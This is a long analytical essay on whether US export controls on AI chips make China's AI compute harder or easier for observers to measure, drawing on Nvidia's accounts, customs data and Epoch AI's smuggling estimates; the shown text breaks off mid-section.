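# Do US chip export controls make China's AI compute harder to see?

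## What does visibility into Chinese AI compute mean, and what records existed before the controls?

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China in order to hold back Chinese AI. An AI chip is a processor built to train and run artificial intelligence models, such as the H100 from the American company Nvidia or the Ascend series from the Chinese company Huawei. The restrictions also changed what records exist of the chips China uses. Chinese companies once bought nearly all their AI chips openly from Nvidia. They now also get them from smugglers and Chinese manufacturers, and rent others in data centres abroad. Analysts disagree about whether the US government knows less about China's computing power as a result, or more, since licences, audits and prosecutions also produce information. Judging either view requires knowing how good the records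 were before the controls.

### Chips, compute and H100-equivalents

Compute is the computing power available for AI. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes it as one of three technical inputs to AI, along with data and algorithms, and argues that it is the easiest to govern. Chips are physical objects, unlike data and algorithms, which can be copied freely. Large AI projects are detectable because they need thousands of chips in data centres that use a lot of power. A chip's speed is easy to measure and report, and a few companies dominate the key steps of the supply chain. In principle, then, a country's compute should be one of the easier strategic resources to count.

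Governments want to know how much AI compute China has because compute affects what a rival can build. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) traces the 2022 controls to officials' interest in scaling laws, the observed pattern that larger training runs yield more capable models. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimates that GPT-4 was trained on about 25,000 processors and cites forecasts that a single model could use millions by 2030. Governments also need an estimate of China's total compute to tell whether the controls are working. But compute is only a rough guide to capability. As AI Frontiers also noted, Chinese models had stayed close to American ones on standard tests by mid-2025 despite the chip shortage, and media reports suggested that up to 80% of China's AI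 chips might be idle.

Chips differ so much in speed that simply counting them is misleading, so researchers convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100s that would supply the same compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, does this in *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* by comparing peak speeds in 8-bit operations, a low-precision arithmetic common in AI work. By that measure, the world's stock had passed 15 million H100e by about the end of 2025. Epoch AI's methodology lists the Siyuan 590, a chip from the Chinese firm Cambricon, at 512 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or 0.26 of an H100. Huawei's Ascend 910C is equivalent to a little under 0.8 of an H100.

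H100-equivalents measure a chip's peak arithmetic but leave out how fast it moves data to and from its memory and to other chips. Both speeds affect how well the chip runs a finished model, and their omission matters particularly for China. The US government treated both as important in April 2025, when it imposed a licence requirement on Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia told its investors that the requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory or interconnect bandwidth. In November 2026 Epoch AI published a separate index that includes both measures.

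### Four things to know, and four observers

Sastry and colleagues use "visibility" to mean the ability to track and assess how people develop and use advanced AI. For Chinese compute, it is more useful to define visibility narrowly, as how accurately an observer can tell how much compute China has, who holds it, where it is and what users do with it.

Knowing the quantity, owner, location or use of AI compute does not necessarily reveal the other three. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of the world's largest AI machines, notes in its discussion of country shares that a machine's location does not settle who uses it, since customers can use many of these machines over a network. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* likewise distinguishes the compute a developer uses from the compute it owns. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, has rented capacity in Johor in southern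 Malaysia, according to Beven's 2025 Economist article, *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia's gear*. Neither a count of chips in China nor a count of chips owned by Chinese companies would include that capacity.

Who is looking matters as much. There are four main observers:

- The chip seller knows its direct customers, their orders and where it shipped the goods. Nvidia, however, sells largely to distributors and server makers, and it loses sight of many chips once those firms resell them. An executive at one server maker told Beven that verifying every end user is "practically impossible".
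- The US government acts mainly through the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls. BIS sees licence applications and can inspect goods abroad. Before October 2022 most sales of AI chips to Chinese companies needed no licence, so BIS had no application to read.
- Customs services see goods that cross their own border, as the exporter or importer declares them.
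- Public researchers, such as Epoch AI and market analysts, see none of this directly. They work from company accounts, trade statistics, court papers and leaks.

US intelligence agencies may know a good deal more from satellites, intercepted messages or informants than the public record suggests, but outsiders cannot assess that knowledge. A wide range in a public estimate is evidence of how precisely outsiders can estimate, and only a proxy for what the US government knows.

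### What Nvidia's accounts could show

The best public record before the controls was a table in Nvidia's annual report. For the year to January 2023, Nvidia reported $5.8 billion of revenue from customers billed in China and Hong Kong, 21% of its total of $27.0 billion. That figure covered all of Nvidia's products and did not separate AI chips from gaming products, which brought in $9.1 billion worldwide that year.

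Epoch AI estimates chip numbers by dividing Nvidia's worldwide AI compute revenue among chip models, using what managers tell investors, and then dividing each model's revenue by an estimated price. A rough version for China shows how much guesswork this involves. Nvidia's compute revenue in the year to January 2023 was $11.3 billion. If China accounted for 21% of that, the same as its share of Nvidia's other revenue, Chinese customers spent about $2.4 billion. Epoch AI puts the price of the A100, then Nvidia's main AI chip, at $10,000 to $15,000, so $2.4 billion would have bought 160,000 to 240,000 chips, or roughly 50,000 to 77,000 H100e. The uncertainty in price alone makes the high estimate about 50% larger than the low one, and the 21% share is also uncertain.

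In a market survey from the same period, the research firm IDC put China's 2022 sales of servers with graphics processors, the family that includes Nvidia's AI chips, at $6 billion, according to Li's *IDC: China's accelerated server market will reach $16.4 billion in 2027*. A server costs more than the chips inside it; Epoch AI cites an estimate of 38% more for a later model with eight H100s. Subtracting a similar premium leaves about $4.3 billion for the chips, nearly twice the figure from Nvidia's accounts. Distributors' margins, a larger premium on older servers, or Chinese purchases that Nvidia invoiced elsewhere could explain the difference, but the published figures are not enough to tell. And 2022 was an easy year to measure, because the controls were in force for less than three months of it.

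Epoch AI's accounting method can be partly checked against shipment totals that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed in late 2025. He said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and 3 million newer Blackwell chips. Epoch AI's model had estimated 4.3 million and 2.5 million. Errors of about 8% and 15% are respectable for an estimate built from accounts, but Huang's totals excluded China, so they can't be used to check the Chinese figures.

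### The Singapore problem

Until 2025 Nvidia broke down its revenue by the customer's billing address, which could differ from where the chips went. Revenue billed to Singapore, for example, rose from $2.3 billion in the year to January 2023 to $23.7 billion two years later. That was 18% of the company's total, although shipments to Singapore made up less than 2%. Nvidia said that customers centralised their invoicing there.

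In the autumn of 2025 the company changed its method. It now sorts revenue by the location of the customer's headquarters, which it considers a better picture of where its business comes from, and it has restated earlier periods (Nvidia's *Segment Information*, a note to its accounts for the year to January 2026, sets out the change). The same sales look considerably more Chinese under the new method:

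| Period | China, by billing address | China, by headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| Year to January 2024 | $10.3 billion | $12.3 billion |
| Year to January 2025 | $17.1 billion | $25.0 billion |
| Quarter to April 2025 | $5.5 billion | $9.7 billion |

For the quarter to April 2025, the restatement cut the revenue attributed to Singapore and the "other" countries by $9.6 billion. About $4.9 billion net moved to the United States and $4.1 billion to China. The shift to China seems at odds with a footnote in the original report for that quarter, in which Nvidia said that US-based customers had ordered more than 99% of the controlled data-centre compute billed to Singapore. They could both be true if Chinese buyers had H20s invoiced through Singapore, because Nvidia's list of controlled products named the H100 and its relatives but not the H20. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter, but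 it has not confirmed this explanation.

Using the old table to measure Chinese demand therefore gave a figure nearly a third too low for the year to January 2025. The new table is a better guide to who owns the chips, but it still does not show where they are. Chips that a Chinese company bought for a data centre in Malaysia would count as Chinese, and chips that a Taiwanese server maker bought and sold on to a Chinese customer would count as Taiwanese. Nvidia estimates that 76% of its data-centre revenue from Taiwan-based customers in the latest full year was for end customers in the United States and Europe, and does not say where the other 24% went. The new table also does not separate AI chips from other products. For the quarter to April 2026, Nvidia reported $4.6 billion from customers with headquarters in China, and it had not yet earned anything from its licences to sell the H200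 there.

Both methods fail when chips are resold. In February 2025, police in Singapore arrested three men over the sale of $390 million of servers containing Nvidia chips. Prosecutors say the servers went to Singaporean firms and then on to Malaysia, and Beven reported that their final destination was unknown. A diversion of that size equals less than 2% of what Nvidia billed to Singapore in a year, so nobody would find it by reading the accounts.

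### Customs statistics, market surveys and cloud bills

Customs statistics track goods rather than invoices, so they are a better guide to where chips go. Taiwan's export figures are often more informative than American ones because the manufacturer TSMC makes Nvidia's high-end chips in Taiwan, and a chip can travel from there to China without entering the US. Customs statistics can also reveal sudden shifts. Beven found that Taiwan exported $3.6 billion of graphics processors to Malaysia in the first quarter of 2025, almost as much as in all of 2024. But these statistics don't track a chip past its declared destination, and they depend on accurate declarations, while smugglers mislabel goods. Researchers can look for gaps between two countries' records of the same trade (mirror trade data), but a gap shows only that the declarations disagree.

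Market surveys such as IDC's were for most purposes the closest thing to a national total, because they aimed to cover all suppliers. However, the 2022 survey, as Li reported it, ranked the companies that sold servers, so it showed who assembled the machines but not who bought them. Inspur, H3C and Nettrix led by value, while Kunqian was second by number of servers.

Cloud providers' billing records come closest to showing how chips are used. A provider knows which account rented which machines and for how long, but generally not what the customer ran on them. The account may also be in the name of a local subsidiary of a company based elsewhere. These records were, and mostly still are, private. In early 2024, Sastry and colleagues listed ideas governments could consider for improving visibility, including mandatory reports from cloud providers on large training runs and an international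 registry of AI chips.

| Record | Quantity | Owner | Location | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's revenue by region | After conversion from dollars | Billing address until 2025, headquarters since | No | No |
| Customs statistics | Declared value and amount | Not in public totals | Declared destination | No |
| Market surveys | Servers or cards sold | Mostly the seller, not the buyer | Country of sale | No |
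| Cloud providers' bills | Machines rented | Account holder | Provider's data centre | Hours, but not the work done |

The last column is nearly empty. Before the controls, an outsider with every public record could estimate how much compute China was buying, but not what Chinese users were doing with it.

### From 95% of the market to 55%

Nvidia's accounts were worth examining because Nvidia had almost the whole market. The usual figure for its share, 95%, comes from the company itself. Huang gave it at a news conference in Taiwan in May 2025, where he called the controls a failure and said the share had since dropped to 50%. Axios (2025) reported the 95% as the share "four years ago", and *US export curbs on AI chips to China 'a failure'* (Vaid, 2025) dated it to the beginning of Joe Biden's presidency, so both point to 2021. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown silicon suppliers gain traction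 as Nvidia struggles* places the same claimed peak in 2022. Nvidia's share may have been lower that year, because the electronics trade site ALLPCB, a weak source, gives Huawei about 10% of China's AI cards in 2022, which would leave Nvidia at most 90%.

Whether Nvidia's share was 90% or 95% makes little difference to the count. An analyst who knew Nvidia's Chinese sales exactly would multiply them by 1.11 for a 90% share, or 1.05 for a 95% share, to get the national total. Ignoring every other supplier would miss between 5% and 10% of the total, which is less than the error from guessing the price of an A100.

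By 2025, Nvidia's sales alone were no longer a good guide to the total number of AI chips sold in China. IDC data reviewed by Reuters put Nvidia's share of the Chinese market that year at 55%, or about 2.2 million of roughly 4 million cards, and Chinese makers' share at nearly 41% (Khaleej Times, *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market*, 2026). An analyst who counted only Nvidia's cards would miss 45% of the market, most of it supplied by Chinese companies. For Huawei, the largest of them, Epoch AI has to rely on estimates by outside analysts.

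Even the 55% figure needs care. It is a share of cards, which is a poor guide to compute because one Chinese chip counts as 0.26 of an H100 and another as nearly 0.8. It is also hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s between late January 2025 and the April licence requirement, or about 400,000 chips at Epoch AI's central price of about $11,400. Sales in the first weeks of January would add to that, but they are unlikely to account for the remaining 1.8 million cards. The rest may be weaker products that needed no licence, stock that reached customers late, or chips that arrived outside legal channels, and each explanation would imply a different total for China's compute.

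### The controls in order

- **October 2022.** The Biden administration barred sales to China of AI chips above set limits on both speed and data transfer. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions trimmed to stay within the limits.
- **October 2023.** The government tightened the rules so that speed alone could put a chip off limits, which ended sales of the A800 and H800. Nvidia began shipping the slower H20 in February 2024.
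- **December 2024.** BIS extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip, and to more chipmaking equipment.
- **April 2025.** On 9 April the government told Nvidia that it needed an export licence to sell the H20 to China. It reversed course in August and granted some licences, which brought in only about $60 million of sales, according to Nvidia.
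- **January 2026.** A new BIS rule opened the way to licensed sales of the more powerful H200. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, expected the sales to ease Chinese companies' shortage of compute in the short term. The first licences followed in February.
- **November 2026.** A rule on remote access took effect on 19 November. It requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

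## Why might the controls hide Chinese compute, and why might they expose it?

Each of these rules stopped some purchases and required paperwork for others. The controls might hide Chinese compute because of where buyers went when the purchases stopped (the displacement argument), or expose it, mostly because of the paperwork (the disclosure argument).

### The two arguments as premises

The displacement argument has four premises:

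1. Before October 2022, nearly all of China's AI chips arrived through recorded sales.
2. The controls moved a large share of the supply to smugglers, Chinese chipmakers and data centres abroad.
3. Observers measure those channels less accurately than they measured open sales.
4. Most of the move would not have happened without the controls.

The disclosure argument also has four:

1. Exporters who apply for a licence must tell the US government things about the buyer that they never had to report for open sales.
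2. Investigations give officials access to the books of intermediaries.
3. The controls reduce China's total compute, which leaves less to be unsure about.
4. China was building its own chips anyway, so the controls are not to blame for how hard those chips are to count.

The two arguments directly contradict each other only over Chinese-made chips, where they rest on different guesses about what would happen without controls. Otherwise, both could be right. For example, BIS could have a file on every company licensed to buy an H200 and still lack a good estimate of how many AI chips are in China.

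The displacement argument is also limited by how little the old records showed. They revealed almost nothing about how the chips were used, so the controls can't have destroyed much public knowledge of that use.

### Who says the controls hide compute?

Most writing on the controls treats visibility as a side issue, and writers who do raise it mostly give it a few sentences. *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026), from Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China's economy, describes the main dispute as one between those who want to protect America's lead in compute and those who fear that tighter controls will speed up Chinese self-reliance. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) criticises the controls because they leak and because better algorithms reduce the need for chips, but it does not mention a loss of information.

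*Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, a 2026 essay by Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, lists "reduced visibility" among five results of the controls. His evidence is that the rules made American firms pull their staff out of Chinese chip factories, so leading companies know much less about Chinese chipmaking and toolmaking. That loss matters to a count of AI chips only indirectly, through factory output, which limits how many chips Huawei can sell. The US government also may not have known what American engineers saw in those factories.

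Triolo also reports that supporters of H200 sales claim, more broadly, that continued business preserves American insight into Chinese AI, but he does not explain how. A seller would presumably learn from orders, support requests and conversations with customers, but this knowledge would mostly be about particular firms and would belong to Nvidia.

Nvidia lost sales to the controls, but Jensen Huang, who ran the company until November 2026, supported only part of the displacement argument. When he called the controls a failure, he was talking about market share and revenue. He said the rest of the Chinese market "is China's technology", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Trying to Best Serve Chinese Market Despite US Export Controls* (2025), which supports the premise that Chinese chips replaced recorded sales. But in the same month he said there was "no evidence of any AI chip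 diversion", because the newest systems weigh nearly two tons and customers monitor themselves, as Fortune reported. That denial would make it hard for Nvidia to argue that the controls had driven chips to smugglers.

David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, said in June 2025 that it was very easy to verify that server racks were where they should be (Alper, 2025, *Trump's AI czar downplays risk AI chip exports could be smuggled*). Other officials have since been less confident. A March 2026 letter from Senator Cotton's office quotes Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, as worrying that the smuggling his agency catches is "just the tip of the iceberg". His remark is one of the few public hints of how much the government thinks it knows, and it suggests that BIS, at least, did not have a reliable total for smuggled chips.

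### Does renting chips give Washington a view?

Tan (2026) makes the fullest case for keeping Chinese companies' cloud access open in order to watch them. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* argues that in 2026 the US government could still learn something about Chinese tech companies through their cloud rentals, and that closing off access would give that up. Cloud providers are able to monitor what customers run, though they generally say they do not. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government collect intelligence from American providers on foreigners outside the United States.

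Tan calls the value of this intelligence an open question, and one of his own observations gives reason to doubt it. He thinks Chinese companies probably prefer to rent in third countries because they know Washington can collect more intelligence within US borders. If so, the customers of greatest interest are the least likely to use the data centres that American agencies can monitor best.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, is more pessimistic about what the government learns from open access, because cloud providers have no binding duty to verify their customers or to share what they know with the government (CNAS, 2026). The two accounts are compatible, since Tan describes what intelligence agencies might collect in secret and CNAS describes the lack of routine reporting. But *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports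 that a US agency was still mapping how Chinese AI firms legally rent Nvidia chips overseas as late as August 2026, which suggests that the government did not already have a clear account of the rental market.

### Closing one channel moves demand to another

The premise that the controls moved compute from one channel to another gets its most careful treatment from Tang and Tran, of the Institute for Security and Technology, a Californian think tank. They draw on discussions with a working group rather than on data, and they describe several ways in which a rule on one channel could change demand in the others:

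- If Chinese companies can buy plenty of H200s, they may rent less from American cloud providers, because owning chips can be cheaper and is less exposed to changes in policy.
- If cloud access tightens while older chips remain obtainable, companies may try to buy hardware instead, which would increase the pressure to smuggle.
- If countries define remote access differently, customers may move to providers outside the United States, or to American providers' foreign data centres.

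Substitution can therefore make compute easier or harder to see. A company that gives up a lease in Malaysia becomes more visible to BIS if it buys licensed H200s instead, and less visible if it buys smuggled chips. Tang and Tran also note that cloud use can look more traceable than exported chips, because providers already meter it for billing. Smuggling, domestic production and rental are probably not equally obscure, though the displacement argument tends to treat them as if they were.

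Smuggling also leaves records. *Covert Compute* (Kondi 2026), a report for the research group C4ADS, uses Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company data to trace three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach China. But counting all the chips is harder than tracing the routes, and the displacement argument depends on how many chips get through.

Some evidence suggests that demand did move this way. Epoch AI argues that the April 2025 licence requirement for the H20 gave buyers an incentive to smuggle, and cites a Financial Times report that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of AI chips into China between April and July. The timing fits, but the figure covers AI chips in general, and some buyers may have wanted chips faster than the H20 all along. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* lists American chips' better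 performance, larger supply and more mature software as reasons to smuggle them, and those reasons existed before April 2025.

A shift to Chinese chips may do more lasting damage to visibility. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a paper on how countries could verify an international AI agreement, proposes a chip-tracking system that relies on a concentrated supply chain. If a few known factories make all the chips, inspectors can follow each one from the production line to the data centre. The same reasoning applies to one country monitoring a rival. Nvidia, an American company, has records of the chips TSMC makes for it, but a chip that a Chinese factory makes for Huawei may never appear in an American company's records.

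Tang and Tran also point out that tighter checks on customers raise a country's fears of espionage and so give it a reason to rely on its own compute, which is a problem for both arguments. Triolo saw this problem in the January 2026 rule on H200 sales, whose conditions included revealing customers. He thought Beijing was unlikely to let Chinese companies comply. The more buyers have to disclose for a licence, the fewer may accept it. Those who refuse can turn to domestic chips, and Washington learns nothing about those from licences. Nvidia had earned nothing from its H200 licences by April 2026, which fits Triolo's prediction, although Beijing had other reasons to discourage imports, such as supporting Chinese chipmakers.

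### Who says the controls expose compute?

The most ambitious version of the disclosure argument is a proposal in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Sellers of high-end AI chips would apply for a licence that identifies the chips, their recipient and any intended transfers, so that officials could track every chip. To catch buyers who later reroute the chips, the paper also proposes tamper-evident cameras in data centres and satellite searches for undeclared sites.

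*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) observes that the existing controls rely on officials being able to verify how buyers use chips after the sale and to detect diversion through third countries, but don't give them the means to do either. An applicant's statement is a new record, but officials can't use it to establish where the chips are unless somebody checks it.

In *To Win the AI Race, Bolster Export Control Enforcement With Intelligence*, Chung (2025), a former US intelligence officer writing soon after the government had allowed H20 sales to resume, argues that closer monitoring would show who was using the chips and what capabilities they supported. Officials need that intelligence to design later controls. Monitoring would not, in his view, cancel out the risk of letting more chips through. His argument applies to sales that the government permits under conditions, because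 BIS would have no licensed buyers to monitor if it refused every sale.

Chung is much less impressed by the system as it stood in September 2025. BIS received intelligence as one-off items by email, briefing book or phone call. Its unit for reviewing information on foreign buyers was under-resourced and underused. Intelligence staff joined investigations of particular companies and dispersed afterwards. Chung proposes a permanent team instead, starting with about ten analysts on loan from agencies such as the CIA and the National Security Agency. They would continuously map smuggling routes and shell companies, and the Treasury's financial intelligence office would flag suspicious payments during licence reviews. He believes agreements between the agencies would be enough to set this up without new legislation.

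This account supports both sides. If Chung is right, the intelligence agencies can collect a good deal that BIS cannot, so the government may know more than public estimates or BIS's files suggest. But the licensing process was not producing the steady flow of intelligence expected under the disclosure argument. Chung acknowledges that, under his plan, companies may report fewer possible violations if they suspect BIS of passing their commercial secrets to spies. He suggests separating companies' compliance reports from intelligence work, with independent reviews to reassure them.

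Investigations have a stronger record. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with diverting $2.5 billion of servers containing Nvidia chips to China. Axios' *AI chip smuggling signals strong Chinese demand* (2026) noted that the industry had repeatedly said such smuggling was not happening. Without the controls there would have been no crime to investigate, but sellers would also have had less reason to hide the sales.

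A control can create records directly, as the remote-access rule of November 2026 does. It requires licences to send advanced AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries where diversion is a risk. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), shipments to qualifying American-owned buyers there are exempt, but the exporter must report them. The reporting requirement seems to be a by-product, because the announcement from BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions and doesn't mention gathering information.

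### A smaller total can still be a less certain one

Whether controls reduce uncertainty about China's compute depends on whether uncertainty means a number of chips or a percentage of the total. Suppose China acquires 100 units of compute, 95 through channels that analysts can measure to within 10% and 5 through channels they can measure only to within 50%. Their estimate of the total could be off by up to 12 units. If the split changes to 55 and 45, roughly the reported 2025 market shares of Nvidia and everyone else, the estimate could be off by up to 28 units. With that split, controls would have to cut the total to about 43 units to bring the maximum error back down to 12, which would still be 28% of the total. These error rates are invented, but they show that a modest cut in Chinese compute would not make up for a large shift into channels that are harder to measure.

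In Rhodium Group's forecasts for 2030, too, strict enforcement lowers the estimate of China's compute without making it more precise, because the uncertainty comes from Chinese chip production either way. If Washington takes a looser approach and lets Chinese companies rent American compute through large US cloud providers, Rhodium expects the United States to have three or five times as much compute as China, depending on how well Chinese chip production goes. With strict enforcement, it expects five to seventeen times as much. China would therefore have 20% to 33% of the American total in the looser case and 6% to 20% in the strict one. Both ranges are 13 or 14 percentage points wide, though comparing them assumes a similar American total in both cases.

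### What would count against each premise

The two arguments conflict over Chinese chipmaking, and its history can support either. The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, writes that the controls "supercharged" a decades-long Chinese drive for self-sufficiency, which implies that the drive came first and that the controls sped it up. The other premises are easier to test, although most tests use public estimates rather than the US government's.

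| Premise | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|
| **Displacement argument** | |
| Nearly all chips once arrived through recorded sales | Large Chinese purchases before October 2022 turn up that Nvidia's accounts and customs data missed |
| The controls moved a large share elsewhere | Smuggled, Chinese-made and rented chips together supply only a small part of China's H100e |
| Observers measure the new channels worse | Independent estimates of those channels agree as closely as estimates of open sales did |
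| The move would not have happened otherwise | Chinese companies were switching to domestic chips and foreign data centres just as fast before October 2022 |
| **Disclosure argument** | |
| Licences yield facts that open sales did not | Few licensed sales go ahead, or BIS can't confirm what applicants tell it |
| Investigations open intermediaries' books | Cases document single shipments but do not improve estimates of the total |
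| The controls shrink what is unknown | The range of estimates, in H100e, is wider than it would have been with open sales, even though the total is smaller |
| China was building its own chips anyway | Chinese orders for domestic chips jump after each new control, well beyond earlier plans |

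## How well can smuggled chips be counted?

Smugglers try not to leave accurate records, so smuggled chips are a hard test of the premise that observers measure the new channels worse than they measured open sales. Nobody has counted these chips directly. CNAS pointed out that American exporters have little reason to look hard at where their goods end up, because they face criminal penalties only for breaking the rules wilfully. Chinese law and an agreement between the two governments reportedly limit what BIS can investigate inside China. Private researchers traced smuggled Western chips in Russia's war effort using weapons that Ukrainian soldiers had recovered, but they have no comparable supply of servers from Chinese data centres.

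Researchers have instead built models that extrapolate from known cases to unknown ones. The most detailed is in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Its median estimate is that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The estimate covers only hardware that physically entered China, not chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

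### What the public cases add up to

Epoch AI began by listing public allegations from 2024 and 2025 that controlled chips had been diverted towards China, leaving out attempts known to have failed. The twelve entries with numbers come to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. The smallest involves a student with six A100s. The two largest are the Super Micro case, at about 141,000 H100e, and chips apparently missing from the data centres of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, at about 111,000 H100e. Together these two make up nearly 90% of the total H100e.

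The real amount could be lower than the list suggests, because courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations and some of the chips may never have reached China. A plea deal supports the allegation about one batch of 1,776 H100s. In the Super Micro case, the indictment explicitly places only $510 million of the $2.5 billion of servers in China, although other passages suggest that at least half of them got there. The real amount could also be higher, because the list includes only the smuggling that journalists and prosecutors have found. Epoch AI thinks the undercount is much larger than any overcount, and is almost certain that the true total exceeds 300,000 H100e.

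The list is also already out of date. Its Megaspeed entry is the difference between the 136,000 or more chips that the company reportedly imported and the roughly 86,000 that Nvidia located. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that Nvidia has since said it identified "substantially" all of the imported chips. If Nvidia is right, the list's total falls by almost 40%. But Grunewald also cites a report by The Information, based on two people's accounts, that Chinese companies moved about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips into China. That would be more than the list's total, though it is unclear how many of those chips Megaspeed had bought.

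### How much smuggling goes undetected?

The first of Epoch AI's two models estimates smuggling at the point where chips leave the legitimate supply chain. It counts the chips in public cases, reduces that count to account for false allegations and chips that never arrived, and divides the result by a detection rate, the share of all smuggling that becomes public. The median detection rate is about 25%.

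Nobody has measured this rate for AI chips. The figure draws on estimates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%), which Epoch AI considers closer comparisons than drug smuggling. Epoch AI also argues that detecting a scheme is easier than intercepting a shipment, because investigators who catch a repeat offender learn about earlier shipments. That seems right, but tax evasion is an imperfect comparison because a tax authority can estimate how much evasion it normally misses by auditing a random sample of returns, which nobody can do with Chinese data centres.

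Epoch AI's 90% range for the detection rate is 10% to 80% in the main text but 10% to 60% in a note. The simulation probably used 60% as the upper end, because the note also gives a median of 24.5%. That is the median of a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) with a 90% range of 10% to 60%. With an upper end of 80%, the median would be 28%.

A simplified version of the model shows how much depends on this rate. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the Super Micro servers reached China, and between none and all of the missing Megaspeed chips. The midpoints of those ranges are about 106,000 and 56,000 H100e, and the ten smaller cases add about 30,000. Taking off 20% for inaccurate reporting, which is also the model's median assumption, leaves about 153,000 H100e of detected smuggling. The total then depends on what share of smuggling that represents:

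| Detection rate | Implied total smuggled |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million H100e |
| 25% | 610,000 H100e |
| 60% | 255,000 H100e |
| 80% | 190,000 H100e |

The total at a 10% detection rate is eight times the total at 80%. The full simulation gives a median of about 530,000 H100e and a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million, so varying the detection rate alone produces almost as wide a range.

New cases do not necessarily reduce the uncertainty about how much compute is smuggled. The Super Micro charges of March 2026 doubled the amount of compute on the list of cases. That could mean smuggling was twice as large as an analyst would have estimated in February, or that investigators were catching a bigger share of it than the analyst had assumed.

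US officials probably know of more smuggling cases than the public does. BIS put a hold on shipments to the buyer in the Super Micro case well before the charges became public, and other investigations may still be secret. But officials could not work out what share of smuggling they are missing just by knowing of more cases. They would need something else, such as intelligence from inside the trade or a way to locate chips remotely.

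### Counting sellers in China

The second model starts from the Chinese market. Selling export-controlled chips is not illegal in China, so sellers advertise and some talk to reporters. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25 of them. A month later the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell the chips and spoke to 11. One seller told the Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000.

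Epoch AI estimates the number of smuggled chips by multiplying the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024 it assumes 38 to 150 sellers, each moving between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. The geometric midpoints of those ranges are about 75 sellers and 1,600 chips each, or 120,000 chips in total. Multiplying the low ends gives under 8,000 chips, and multiplying the high ends gives 1.8 million. Both extremes are unlikely, but the gap between them shows how uncertain an estimate based on newspaper reports is. For 2025 Epoch widens the range to 20 to 200 sellers, because fewer reports counted them, and allows for some much bigger dealers during the months when Nvidia could not sell the H20.

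The model then adds chips that users arranged to import privately, which reporters would not come across in the market. Epoch AI guesses that sellers handle about 82% of smuggled chips, with a range of 57% to 96%. The resulting median estimate is about 700,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Sellers' claims are also unreliable, because sellers have a commercial reason to exaggerate their stock and two brokers may be offering the same chips. CNAS ran into similar problems when it searched three Chinese websites and found 57 listings for servers with export-controlled chips and 75 for individual cards. Where sellers gave a quantity, the average was about 1,200 chips for a server listing and 400 for a card listing. If every listing had offered the average quantity, the total stock would have been nearly 100,000 H100s in December 2024. But only some listings on one of the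 sites gave quantities, at least some listings were probably fake, and the largest deals were unlikely to be advertised. CNAS therefore treats the listings mainly as evidence that a market exists.

### Combining the two models

Almost every smuggled chip must leave a legitimate supply chain and reach a buyer in China, so the two models should give about the same answer. Their medians, 530,000 and 700,000 H100e, are close given their wide ranges. Both are Monte Carlo simulations, which draw a random value for each uncertain input, calculate a total, and repeat many times. Epoch AI combined them by averaging their draws, with more weight on the first model because indictments give specific quantities.

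The combined median of 660,000 H100e is closer to the second model's median, even though the first model has more weight, because both models produce some very high totals that pull up the averages. Averaging also makes the combined interval narrower than either model's, since an extreme draw from one model is usually paired with an ordinary draw from the other. The combined estimate therefore has a low end of 290,000 H100e, compared with 180,000 and 230,000 for the separate models.

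The narrower interval makes sense if the two models make unrelated errors that partly cancel. If one model is about right and the other is badly wrong, and nobody knows which, averaging them gives false precision. Giving each model an even chance of being right would produce a range of roughly 200,000 to 1.9 million. The errors are also probably related, because five of the twelve cases on the diversion list also appear in the resale evidence, and Epoch AI acknowledges that some of the chips the Financial Times found on sale in 2025 may be Super Micro servers from the indictment.

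### Do the other estimates confirm it?

Two earlier estimates look similar. In June 2025 CNAS estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a 90% interval of roughly 20,000 to 800,000. It simulated two kinds of smuggling operation. In one, shell companies buy fairly small batches from resellers. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies as fronts, buy larger quantities directly from server makers or chip companies, and send some of the chips to China.

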